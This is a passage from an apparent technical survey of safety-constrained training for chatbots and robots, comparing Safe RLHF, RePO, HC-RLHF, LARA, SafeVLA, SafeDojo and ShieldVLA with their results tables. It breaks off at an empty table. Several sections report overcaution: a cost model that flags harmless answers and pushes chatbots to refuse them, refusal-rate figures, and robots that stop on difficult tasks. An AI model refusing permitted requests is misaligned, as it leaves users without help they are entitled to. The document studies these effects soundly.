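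This is worse than the averaging problem in the example of the robot carrying water, where a dry delivery has zero harm. Here, a very safe answer has a negative cost, which cancels out harm elsewhere. Because of how the cost model learns from the safety labels, $\sigma(C)$ is roughly its estimate of the probability that an annotator would call the answer harmful, so the cost doesn't measure the amount of harm. The probability is 99.3% at a cost of 5 and practically zero at −10, so a chatbot could meet the limit while about half its answers were almost certainly harmful. Lowering the safe answer's cost further, to −20, would benefit nobody, but it would allow the other answer to get worse.

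Peng and colleagues showed that this can happen in training. They started with a chatbot whose average cost was already under the limit, even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the limit on average cost did not make it safer.

Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization or RePO, counts only the costs above zero. It maximises the average of

$$R - \lambda \max(C, 0)$$

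The answers at −10 and 5 now contribute 0 and 5, so the average violation is 2.5 and the safe answer can't cancel out the unsafe one. In each training batch, safe answers affect the chatbot only through their helpfulness, while unsafe ones also carry the penalty. The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises, up to a cap, whenever a batch contains a violation, and it never falls.

Peng and colleagues prove that this objective, without the cap, has the same solution as a rule that forbids every unsafe answer. But the proof is about the ideal solution. In practice, training samples a limited number of answers and relies on an imperfect cost model, so RePO doesn't guarantee that every answer is safe. It did do better than Safe RLHF on two small chatbots:

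| Starting model | Training | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Instruction-following only | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

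The figures in the third column come from the same cost model that guided RePO's training, so they probably make RePO look better than it is. GPT-4's figures are much lower, partly because it judged a different mix of prompts, but RePO is well ahead in them too.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) goes further and restricts the whole distribution of harm scores. The new chatbot's answers should exceed any given score no more often than a reference chatbot's do, so extra-safe answers can't make up for a larger share of severely harmful ones. The protection is weak if the reference chatbot often gives harmful answers. The resulting chatbots were less harmful than those from Safe RLHF and about as helpful.

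### A safety test before release

A chatbot can also meet the limit during training and miss it on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test to catch this. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside, trains on the rest, and then has the finished chatbot answer the unused ones. From the costs of those answers it computes a cautious estimate of the true average:

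$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of the $m$ test answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of those costs. The factor $t$ depends on how much confidence the developer wants, and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence when $m$ is large. If $U$ is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the original model.

Suppose the limit is 0, the average test cost is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 5. With 4,000 test answers, $U$ is about −0.10 and the chatbot passes. With 400, $U$ is about 0.12 and it fails, because 400 answers are too few to rule out a true average above zero. To make failing the test less likely, HC-RLHF also trains the chatbot against a stricter limit, by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.

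At 90% confidence, the chance of releasing a chatbot whose true average cost is over the limit is at most 10%. This guarantee assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the test. It covers only the average of the cost model's scores, so the answers scored −10 and 5 could still pass.

Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times with a small model, at 90% confidence. Every chatbot passed the test, and none exceeded the limit when checked on a larger set of prompts. Thirty successes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, so the result agrees with the guarantee but is a weak test of it. In a second experiment, they tried five limits between 0 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but they ran each method only once at each limit.

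### A simpler cost model and a fixed penalty

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the cost model itself is at fault. In one of their examples, a user writing a novel asks how a character could pick a lock. The chatbot answers that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model scored that answer as clearly unsafe, apparently because of the topic.

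They also point out that comparisons can outweigh the safety labels. Five answers to the same prompt give only five labels but ten comparisons. Even if all five are harmless, each comparison pushes up the cost of the slightly worse answer, which can end up above zero. Their own cost model is trained only on safe or unsafe labels for 2,500 examples and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Annotators in *BeaverTails* agreed more on those labels than on rankings of harm, which supports this choice.

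To compare the two cost models, Pandit and colleagues had human experts review 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF chatbot. The new cost model marked 786 of them safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The old one marked only 94 safe, and the experts agreed on 86. The old model therefore flagged at least 628 answers that the experts considered safe. The test set was weighted toward sensitive topics and attempts to trick the chatbot, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary questions. Still, training against a cost model with this many false alarms encourages a chatbot to refuse harmless requests.

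The second change is to replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty:

$$\text{score} = \text{average reward} - \lambda \max(\text{average cost} - \text{limit},\, 0)$$

There is no penalty while the average cost is under the limit. Above the limit, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the penalty outweigh any gain in reward. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 10 and the developer will tolerate an overshoot of 0.01, $\lambda = 10/0.01 = 1{,}000$ is enough. This guarantee applies only to the chatbot with the best possible score, which training may not find. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate $\lambda$ by experiment.

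The method doesn't certify individual answers, despite being called "certifiable", as its developers acknowledge. But it does make it harder for a low-cost answer to offset a high-cost one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the costs of −10 and 5 become about 0 and 0.99, and their average of 0.50 would exceed any reasonably strict limit.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new chatbot beat Safe RLHF 677 to 455 on harmlessness and 602 to 503 on helpfulness, with the rest tied. Its advantage looked much larger on 120 prompts designed to trick the chatbot, where it gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. However, the new cost model scored those answers, and the new chatbot had been trained using that same model.

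### Changing the balance after training

All these methods have to retrain the chatbot when the limit changes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, a method that leaves the chatbot as it is. The chatbot writes several answers to each prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$. The table shows how the choice depends on $\lambda$. The rewards and costs are invented, but $\lambda = 0.6$ is the value LARA found for Llama 3.2-3B, and $\lambda = 2.0$ is a deliberately high value from the same experiments.

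| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but partly harmful | 3.0 | 4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | −5.0 |
| Useful and safe | 2.0 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.5 | −3 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 6.5 |

The model gives the harmful answer when there is no penalty and refuses when the penalty is heavy. LARA finds a penalty weight $\lambda$ between these extremes by scoring sample answers to a small set of prompts. Raising $\lambda$ never increases the average cost, so a simple search finds the value at which the average cost just meets the limit.

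With enough prompts and sample answers, this value provably comes close to the ideal one. The proof covers choosing between complete answers. Developers can also use the same score to steer a chatbot word by word, but then the value is only a reasonable guess. In both cases, LARA limits average harm, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones.

On 1,024 test prompts, choosing between complete answers with LARA balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other method that didn't retrain the chatbot, though Safe RLHF did best overall. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, changing $\lambda$ from 0 to 2.0 made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned reward and cost models. If they are right, AI judges may also have failed to separate the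 two qualities in tests of the other methods. Changing $\lambda$ may instead mostly affect the learned scores and do little for the answers themselves. Human ratings could settle which explanation is right.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, make the balance adjustable by editing the chatbot's weights, the numbers that training sets. They train four copies of a model to be helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful, reversing the labels to get the bad versions. Subtracting the unhelpful copy's weights from the helpful copy's gives a helpfulness vector $v_{\text{help}}$, and the other two copies give a harmlessness vector $v_{\text{safe}}$ in the same way. The final weights are

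$$\theta = \theta_0 + a\,v_{\text{help}} + b\,v_{\text{safe}}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting model. Changing $a$ or $b$ takes seconds. There is no cost limit, so developers have to find good values by testing, and nothing guarantees a particular level of safety.

Llama 3.1-8B refused 10.1% of harmless factual questions with preference vectors and 21.2% with Safe RLHF. Human raters also ranked answers from four methods. On helpfulness, preference vectors won 77.5% of pairings and Safe RLHF won 31.8%. On harmlessness, Safe RLHF was slightly ahead, at 55.0% to 52.2%.

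### What changes when the agent acts

All these experiments are about chatbots, and several of their assumptions don't hold for a robot or for software that takes actions. One assumption is that an annotator can judge an answer as a whole. Safe RLHF attaches the cost to the end of the answer and handles only one question and one reply. *BeaverTails* labels a question-answer pair safe if the answer is good, even when the question is dangerous. But if a robot breaks a glass three seconds into a task, finishing the task well doesn't undo the damage.

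A chatbot's answer also has no effect on the next test prompt, so developers can test any number of chatbots on the same prompts. But a robot's movements affect what it sees next. If a new policy makes the robot carry the plates along a different route, it will meet obstacles that never appeared in the old recordings. HC-RLHF would therefore need new runs for every candidate policy, and 4,000 runs on a physical robot would be slow and would probably cause some damage. LARA has a similar problem, because a value of $\lambda$ that suits the situations in the sample may not suit those that the robot's own actions lead to.

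Text can also be checked before a user sees it. Ji and colleagues suggest rejecting unsafe answers and generating new ones, and LARA discards all but one candidate answer. A robot can't try several ways of pouring a glass of water and then undo the ones that spill. It can compare several possible movements before making one, but the cost model then has to score predicted outcomes, and it will miss any spill that the predictions leave out.

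Finally, the annotators often disagreed about which answer was more harmful, even though they could read the complete question and answers. People who rate a robot usually have less information. A video of a gripper putting down a phone doesn't show how hard it squeezed, and the owner may not notice the cracked screen until the next day.

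## Training robots under a limit on safety violations

A simulator records the position of every object and every contact, so a short program can tell whether the robot has just knocked something over without having to infer it from video. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to apply the approach of Safe RLHF to robots. The reward and the cost come from rules written into the simulator, and no person rates the robot's behaviour.

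### The tasks

The team's benchmark, Safety-CHORES, consists of household tasks in automatically generated virtual homes. In the navigation task the robot must reach a named object, in the pick-up task it must grasp an object already in view, and the fetch task combines the two. The robot has one camera facing forward and another pointed at its arm. At each step it picks one of 20 actions, such as moving 20 centimetres, turning 6 or 30 degrees, or approaching an object with the arm. An attempt fails if the robot hasn't finished after 600 steps. The tests use 200 homes for navigation, 171 for pick-up and 172 for fetch, none of which appear in training.

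Training starts from SPOC, a policy that learned household tasks by imitating millions of frames of expert demonstrations. In the navigation tests, SPOC succeeded 43% of the time and broke safety rules about 13.5 times per attempt.

### Five hazards as yes-or-no rules

At every step, the simulator checks five rules. The examples below come from videos on the *SafeVLA* project page.

| Hazard | The cost is 1 when the robot... | Example |
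|---|---|---|
| Corner | collides in a place where little of the surrounding floor is reachable | Stuck in a narrow hallway, bumping into furniture |
| Blind spot | hits something it saw recently but can't see now | Running into the edge of a wall |
| Fragile collection | touches and disturbs an object in a dense group | Knocking over everything around a spray bottle |
| Critical point | disturbs an object that was already unstable | Tipping a mailbox off a rack |
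| Dangerous equipment | touches and disturbs an object on a danger list | Dragging a pitchfork |

Some of these checks would be impossible for a human rater. To find unstable objects, the simulator gives every object in the scene a tiny push (0.2 newtons, for example), waits to see which ones move too far, and puts everything back. The corner rule counts the reachable and unreachable points on the map within a fixed radius of the robot. The policy never gets this information, so it has to learn from its two cameras which situations lead to a safety violation.

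At every step, each rule the robot breaks adds 1 to the cost of the run. A robot that pushes against a door frame for 30 steps can therefore add 30, while one that tips a knife off a table adds 1. Zhang and colleagues left out severity on purpose because it depends on the setting. Broken glassware in a laboratory, for example, is worse than a dropped cup at home. The rules also don't cover people, speed or grip force.

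Some violations take several steps to unfold, as when the robot bumps a table and a cup falls off a moment later. The violation is recorded only at the last step, so the training algorithm has to identify which earlier movement caused it.

### Setting the limit and training

The SafeVLA team based its limit on results from FLaRe, an existing method that trains the same starting policy with a reward only for task success. In navigation, FLaRe's safety cost settled at about 11.6 per run, and the team set SafeVLA's limit at 20% of that, or 2.32. The limit is therefore relative to a robot trained without a safety objective and is not based on how many collisions a household would tolerate.

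From here SafeVLA follows the Lagrangian method. After each batch of runs it updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda_{\text{old}} + 0.035\,(\text{average cost} - \text{limit})$$

The multiplier starts at 0.001, so safety violations hardly matter at first. With SPOC's average cost of 13.5, the first update adds $0.035 \times 11.2 \approx 0.39$ to the multiplier, and each violation then cancels roughly 0.39 of the reward for completing a task. Once the average cost is down to 1.85, an update lowers the multiplier by only 0.016, so the penalty falls much more slowly than it rose.

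In navigation, the average cost usually fell below the limit within about a million steps and stayed there. Success also rose quickly at first, then more slowly. Training ran for 15 million steps in navigation and pick-up and 25 million in fetch. Each attempt lasts at most 600 steps, so 15 million steps is at least 25,000 attempts. The earliest attempts had about a dozen violations each.

### Results on the three tasks

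| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick-up | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Fetch | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

SafeVLA had a higher success rate and fewer safety violations than FLaRe in every task. The gains in success are small, while the reductions in violations are much larger. In navigation, the gain of 4.3 percentage points is about nine homes out of 200, which could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that success didn't fall.

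Zhang and colleagues summarise these results as an 83.58% reduction in cost and a 3.85% gain in success. The cost reduction is calculated from the sum over the three tasks, which was 62.8 for FLaRe and 10.3 for SafeVLA. Fetch makes up 69% of FLaRe's total, so it largely determines the overall reduction. The reductions for the individual tasks are 85%, 95% and 81%. Average success rose by 3 percentage points, from 78% to 81%, which is a relative gain of 3.85%.

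The paper also gives two values for SafeVLA's fetch cost, 8.084 in the comparison of methods and 8.984 in the tests with altered lighting and colours. The headline figure matches the first value. The second would make the reduction 82.1%. If the fetch limit was also 20% of FLaRe's cost, it was about 8.7, so SafeVLA is just under the limit by the first value and just over it by the second.

Even the lower value means about eight violations per fetch. The paper doesn't report a safe success rate, so the number of deliveries without violations is unknown. It reports that no SafeVLA run had more than 10 violations, and that FLaRe's worst run had 35 times as many as SafeVLA's worst. The limit of 10 seems unlikely to hold for fetch, where the average is already about eight.

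Corners and blind spots accounted for 96% of FLaRe's cost, and SafeVLA reduced that part from 11.52 per run to 1.63, so the improvement is mainly that the robot bumps into things less. Contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 per run with FLaRe to 0.065 with SafeVLA, although the paper says that every category improved. (The starting policy was worse than both, at 0.218.) Over 200 homes, this would be 13 contacts instead of 4, a difference small enough that it might be noise. But a limit on the total cost does little to prevent such an increase, because nine more contacts would add only 0.045 to an average cost that is allowed to reach 2.32.

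### Why success did not fall

FLaRe was more likely to fail on runs with many collisions. A likely reason is that a robot with 600 steps to find a bowl can wedge itself into a hallway corner, where it collides repeatedly and runs out of time. Learning to stay out of the corner fixes both problems. FLaRe was below the trade-off curve between safety and task success, so it had room to improve on both.

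The cost signal may also have made learning easier, because many costs arrive at the moment of a collision, while the reward depends only on how the run ends.

A robot can collide with objects and still complete its task. In one of the project's videos, a baseline robot pushes a cooler across the floor, scatters billiard balls, hits a drawer repeatedly with its arm, and then picks up the bowl it was looking for. In a case like this, only the cost trains the robot to avoid the collisions.

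Zhang and colleagues say that SafeVLA removes the link between safety violations and task failure, so that the robot is about as safe when it fails as when it succeeds. But the correlation they report is still significant by the usual standard (p = 0.0136), though the evidence for a link is weaker than it was for FLaRe.

### Fixed penalties and stricter limits

A fixed penalty based on the same cost signal didn't work as well as SafeVLA. FLaRe-RS subtracts the cost from FLaRe's reward with a constant weight. In navigation, this reduced the cost from 12.36 to 4.76, but success also fell from 82.2% to 75%. SafeVLA's cost was less than half of FLaRe-RS's, and it succeeded in 86.5% of homes.

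A badly chosen weight could explain this, so the team tried fixed weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. None of those that met the limit on safety violations matched SafeVLA's success rate. This favours the adaptive multiplier, but the test is coarse because each weight is ten times the last. If training always found the best policy, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should do about as well, because the robot would be maximising the same score. SafeVLA's advantage must therefore come either from how the multiplier changes during training or from the gaps between the tested weights. A weight of 0.3, for example, might have achieved a success rate much closer to SafeVLA's.

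The team also varied the limit in navigation:

| Limit, as a share of FLaRe's cost | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.8% | 5.91 |
| 20% | 86.5% | 1.85 |
| 10% | 82.2% | 1.16 |

Going from 50% to 20% removes more than two-thirds of the violations and barely reduces success. Going from 20% to 10% removes another 0.7 violations per run but lowers success by about nine homes out of 200. This fits the expected trade-off, in which the first safety improvements reduce success the least, although the last drop in success is again small enough to be chance.

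The training environment also affects safety and success. When the team used the same method in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, the policy had a cost of 5.01 in the normal test homes and succeeded only 64.5% of the time. The missing hazards are probably only part of the reason, since a robot trained in single rooms will also be worse at finding its way through a house.

The choice of starting policy seems to matter less. The team applied the method to four other policies and tested them in ordinary virtual homes from ProcTHOR, the generator behind the benchmark. The safety cost per run fell by 3.5 to 13.2, and the change in success rate ranged from −2.1 to +5.7 percentage points.

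### Impossible tasks and unfamiliar homes

To see what the robot does when it can't succeed, the team set up scenes with novel goals and unfamiliar instructions in which every policy failed nearly every time. FLaRe's average safety cost rose to 71.68, while SafeVLA's was 2.20 and that of SPOC, the policy both started from, was 14.63. Training on task success alone had made the cost almost five times as high, perhaps because the robot had learned that trying harder is rewarded. SafeVLA usually explored cautiously for a while and then more or less stopped.

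Stopping is the right response to an impossible task. Stopping when a task is merely difficult would be over-cautious, but the ordinary success rates show no sign of this.

SafeVLA also did better than FLaRe when the team replaced words in the navigation instructions with synonyms. FLaRe's success rate fell to 57.0% and its safety cost rose to 41.5, while SafeVLA's success rate fell to 74.9% and its cost was 2.5. In a separate set of 81 types of scene, including shops and hospitals, SafeVLA had an average cost of 1.0 against FLaRe's 10.5, with about the same success rate (39% and 37%). SafeVLA was less robust on the Fetch task, where changing the colours of walls, floors and doors raised its cost from 9.0 to 15.3.

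Another test is weaker than it looks because its new safety rules mostly cover the same collisions as the original ones. GPT-4 examined the robots' mistakes and proposed five new rules, covering things like contact with household appliances and getting stuck in doorways. SafeVLA had never trained on these rules and still broke them far less often than FLaRe. But for each new rule, 95% to 100% of the violations were also violations of the original rules.

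### From the simulator to a physical robot

Zhang and colleagues show a physical robot only in videos, without success rates or violation counts, and they name the reliance on simulation as their main limitation. In earlier tests by its developers, SPOC succeeded in 56% of real-world attempts, so some of the skill carries over from simulation, but this doesn't establish whether the caution does too. Measuring that would also take new tools, because a real kitchen has no built-in record of which objects are unstable.

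*VLSA* (2025) raises a different objection, that training under a limit on violations makes them less likely but adds no check of the robot's movements against a physical boundary while it operates. Tayal and Nambi, who later re-tested SafeVLA, add that some violations often remain after such training.

SafeVLA also needs at least 25,000 attempts, many of them with collisions, which makes it impractical for situations that no simulator reproduces well.

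### Practising inside a learned world model

*SafeDojo* (2026) moves these trials into a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's camera would see if the robot made a given movement. The team started with Wan 2.2, a general video generator, and trained it further on 1,500 recorded runs for each group of four tasks. Half of those runs contained a collision. The runs came from an ordinary simulator, but once the world model is trained, the policy can practise in it without causing any more collisions in that simulator or in the real world.

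The policy practices in chunks of eight movements. It takes the current frame and outputs a chunk, the world model generates the next eight frames, and the policy continues from the last one. A smaller network estimates from each generated frame whether the task is complete. A second small network estimates the probability that each movement will touch an obstacle, based on the proposed movements and the world model's internal summary of the scene. The cost of a run, which is limited to 0.2, is the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities. Averaging only the highest values keeps a brief collision from being diluted by hundreds of harmless steps.

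The policy imagines 16 runs from the same starting point, and training favours the ones that are better than their group. For each run it computes

$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{s_r} - \eta\,\frac{c - \bar c}{s_c}$$

where $r$ is the run's reward, $c$ is its cost, $\bar r$ and $\bar c$ are the group averages, and $s_r$ and $s_c$ are the standard deviations. The multiplier $\eta$ plays the role of $\lambda$.

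Suppose the group has an average reward of 0.5 and an average cost of 0.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. A hasty run with a reward of 0.8 and a cost of 0.7 scores $1.5 - 2\eta$, and a careful run with a reward of 0.7 and a cost of 0.1 scores $1 + \eta$. The hasty run scores higher at $\eta = 0.1$, 1.3 to 1.1, but the careful run scores higher at $\eta = 0.2$, 1.2 to 1.1.

The average cost of 0.3 is over the limit, so $\eta$ rises, but only by $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$. SafeDojo makes only 20 to 100 updates, so the starting value of $\eta$ has a lasting effect. On one task, the safe success rate was 38% when $\eta$ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. An adaptive multiplier is supposed to save developers from choosing a weight by hand, but here it mostly didn't. The team chose 0.2 using a task that also counts towards its final results, though it is only one of 16 tasks.

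A second comparison of fixed and adaptive weights on a robot used the same task. With $\eta$ fixed at 0.3, the robot succeeded in 68% of runs and succeeded safely in 46%. When $\eta$ started at 0.3 and could change, it succeeded in 60% and succeeded safely in 48%. Judging by the percentages, each test probably had 50 runs, which would mean the adaptive version had one more safe success but four fewer successes overall.

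### How SafeDojo compares

The main tests use SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks from *VLSA* in which a robot arm has to avoid an obstacle. At Level I the obstacle is near the target object. At Level II it is farther away but in the arm's path, and none of the policies trained on such layouts. The team also ran five tasks on physical robot arms, with a box in the way and ten attempts per task. Each cell gives the success rate, then the safe success rate, both in percent.

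| Method | Level I | Level II | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of collision-free runs | 52.1 / 39.0 | 52.1 / 43.4 | 20 / 10 |
| Task reward only | 54.1 / 39.9 | 52.1 / 43.3 | 36 / 14 |
| SafeVLA's method | 54.3 / 45.0 | 56.5 / 49.5 | 40 / 36 |
| World model, task reward only (WMPO) | 60.6 / 44.9 | 55.8 / 46.1 | 52 / 18 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5 / 53.3 | 57.0 / 49.6 | 76 / 70 |

This is a useful outside test of SafeVLA, with a different robot and starting policy. SafeVLA's method again made the robot safer without lowering average success. The improvement was much smaller than in Safety-CHORES, and it disappeared in the longest Level I tasks, which each involve moving two objects. In those tasks, success was 38% with SafeVLA's method and 49% with the task reward alone, while safe success was nearly the same (31.0% and 31.5%).

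SafeDojo was clearly ahead at Level I and tied with SafeVLA's method at Level II. Part of its lead may come from training a separate policy for each task, while SafeVLA's policies seem to have covered four tasks each. SafeDojo also needed fewer unsafe runs, with 750 recorded collision runs per group of tasks compared with 4,282 for one of the SafeVLA policies.

In tests on the real arm, the world model without a safety cost completed 26 of 50 attempts, but only 9 without touching the box. SafeDojo completed 38, 35 of them safely. It adapted to the arm using 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no real collisions. Fifty attempts is a small sample, and "safe" means only that the robot didn't touch the box.

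### When the world model is wrong

A policy trained in a world model learns the model's mistakes. If the generated video lets the arm pass through the edge of a box, or the box fades away after a few seconds, a dangerous route looks short and free of violations, so training makes the robot more likely to take it. If the video instead shows a contact that wouldn't really happen, the robot learns to avoid a safe route.

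Such errors can build up because each chunk starts from the last generated frame. Most practice runs last up to 240 steps (30 chunks in a row), and the longest last up to 512 steps (64 chunks). The team sometimes froze the input frames during training so that the model would learn to cope with imperfect video.

The contact predictor worked fairly well on generated scenes. Given one step with a contact and one without, it ranked the two correctly 97% of the time in the best group of tasks and 91% in the longest tasks. But enforcing a limit of 0.2 also requires accurate probabilities. If the predictor ranks every step correctly but gives probabilities half as high as they should be, a policy can reach twice the limit and still pass.

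The results show some sign of this gap. After training, the predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit, but on the task used for tuning, the arm touched the obstacle in 28% of runs in the ordinary simulator. The two figures measure different things, and *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting the limit in imagined runs doesn't establish that the robot will meet it in use. The predictor also learned from labels that record only whether contact occurred, so they treat a light brush the same as a hard blow, and missing the obstacle by a millimetre as perfectly safe.

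## Applying safety pressure only at dangerous moments

SafeVLA and SafeDojo weight safety violations by a single multiplier that applies to the whole run. Suppose a robot has to cross an empty hallway to fetch something from a cluttered kitchen, where it averages two collisions per visit and succeeds half the time. If success is worth 1 and the multiplier is 0.4, entering the kitchen scores $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$ on average and staying in the hallway scores 0. Training can then make the robot avoid the kitchen before it has learned to move carefully there.

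Tayal and Nambi's method, ShieldVLA, is meant to prevent this. Training uses only the task reward while the robot can still continue safely. When danger is close, it drops the task reward and pushes the robot's actions back towards safety. To tell these situations apart, the method needs the current safety margin and an estimate of the worst margin still to come.

### The worst margin still to come

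The safety margin $\ell(s)$ is positive when state $s$ is safe and negative during a violation. For a robot carrying a glass of water, it could be the distance to the nearest laptop minus 10 centimetres.

A positive margin now doesn't guarantee safety later. A cart one metre from a wall may already be moving too fast to stop. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, deals with this by giving each state a value based on its future. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) defines the value as the best achievable worst margin:

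$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t)$$

Each policy $\pi$ has a smallest margin that the robot would ever reach by following it from state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the highest of these margins. If $V(s)$ is zero or more, at least one policy can keep the robot safe from then on, but if it is negative, every policy eventually causes a violation. Safe steps can't make up for a collision, because the formula takes a minimum instead of a sum.

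Computing this value exactly is impractical for a robot that sees through cameras. ShieldVLA therefore trains a network, called the safety critic, to estimate it for each action. Leaving out chance events, the update is

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\}$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. According to *$\lambda$-Reachability* (2026), the discount factor $\gamma$ is there because repeated updates might otherwise never settle on one answer. It can be read as the probability that the run continues for another step, and as it approaches 1 the result approaches the true worst margin.

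Suppose a cart is driving straight towards a table, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Working backwards from the collision at step 3 gives:

| Step | Margin | Value of driving straight on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.07) = −0.013 |

The cart is within its limits at steps 1 and 2, but both values are already negative. Suppose it can also turn at step 2 and reach a safe spot with a value of 0.2. Turning is worth $0.02 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.20$, so the value of driving on at step 1 rises to $0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.23$. The mistake is therefore driving straight at step 2, when the cart could still have turned. SafeVLA's cost signal, which assigns such a violation to its last step, is less specific. Zhang and colleagues leave better ways of assigning blame for future work.

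Discounting also weakens warnings of later danger. If turning were impossible and the cart had a margin of 0.8 one step before step 1, its value there would be about 0.07, which looks safe even though a crash is certain. ShieldVLA reduces this problem by using $\gamma = 0.99$ in four of its five test environments and 0.95 in the other.

In three of the environments, the update also uses the action the current policy would take next rather than the best one available, so the critic estimates whether the robot will stay safe under its current policy. A clumsy robot could get low values in a kitchen that a careful robot could cross safely, which would bring back some of the excessive caution the method is meant to remove.

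### The gate

During training, the critic scores the action the policy would take at each recorded moment. If the score is above a small threshold, the policy gets an ordinary reinforcement learning update based on task reward. Otherwise, it gets a recovery update, which shifts the action to raise the critic's score.

Suppose the robot's hand is about to pass over the laptop. The task reward pushes it forward with a strength of 1, and the safety signal pushes it back with a strength of 0.8. An ordinary penalty adds the two, which leaves a forward push of 0.2. The gate removes the task reward's push, so only the safety signal's push back remains.

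Like SafeVLA, ShieldVLA uses a cost limit and an adjustable multiplier, but its multiplier affects only the recovery updates. After training, the robot runs without the critic or the gate.

The threshold determines how early recovery begins. Tayal and Nambi varied it for a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.05 increased success from 42% to 46% and reduced cost from 4.24 to 0.82. At 0.15, cost fell to 0.08, but success dropped to 41%. At 0.20, which they used for their main results, success was 37%.

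### Scoring camera frames

The critic needs a margin for every frame, and a camera doesn't measure one. Tayal and Nambi have a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, estimate it. For the car and a small wheeled robot, the model answers five questions about each frame with numbers from 0 to 1, and each answer has a weight:

- how close the nearest obstacle is (5)
- whether the robot is heading towards it (4)
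- whether they are touching (5)
- how much of the obstacle is hidden (2)
- how little room the robot has to manoeuvre (3)

The weighted answers add up to a severity $\rho$ between 0 and 19. To convert this into a margin, Tayal and Nambi label each recorded run as safe or unsafe, give every frame the label of its run, and fit two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that predict the label from the severity:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\rho+b)}}, \qquad \ell = -(a\rho + b)$$

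With invented values of $a = 0.5$ and $b = -4$, a frame with a severity of 6.6 has a margin of 0.7 and counts as safe. A frame with a severity of 13.8 has a margin of −2.9.

This requires much less information than SafeVLA, which needs a simulator to check every step, but the scores are poor. In the household navigation task from Safety-CHORES, SafeVLA's benchmark, the model was given one frame from an unsafe run and one from a safe run. It rated the frame from the unsafe run as more dangerous about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the problem is that frames are labeled by run, and most frames in an unsafe run look harmless. On 160 frames from the wheeled robot, chosen to include many hard cases and checked against true distances, the figure was 51%.

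Tayal and Nambi then showed a larger model some pairs of frames that the scorer had ranked wrongly and asked it to propose new questions. It proposed two, about overlap with the obstacle and distance to its edge, and the figure rose to 61%. Both new questions are close to ones already on the list.

The method scores every frame, including safe ones, but the household prompt states that the simulator has detected a violation. The prompt also includes a question about whether the robot hit something it had seen earlier, which can't be answered from a single frame.

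The final robots still did fairly well. With a smaller scorer that ranked the hard frames correctly only 50–55% of the time, the wheeled robot succeeded in 56% of runs, with a safety cost of 7.59. With the larger scorer, it succeeded in 54%, with a safety cost of 6.90. ShieldVLA may need only a rough danger signal, or much of its benefit may come from other parts of the training.

### Results in five simulated environments

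The wheeled robot had to reach a coloured ball with an obstacle in the way, and a robot arm had to reach a target without touching an upright cylinder. The other tests used the car and two Safety-CHORES tasks, navigation and fetch. Each cell shows the percentage of runs that succeeded, then the average cost per run. Tayal and Nambi count a run as successful only if it reaches the goal with no violations.

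| Method | Car | Wheeled robot | Navigation | Fetch | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
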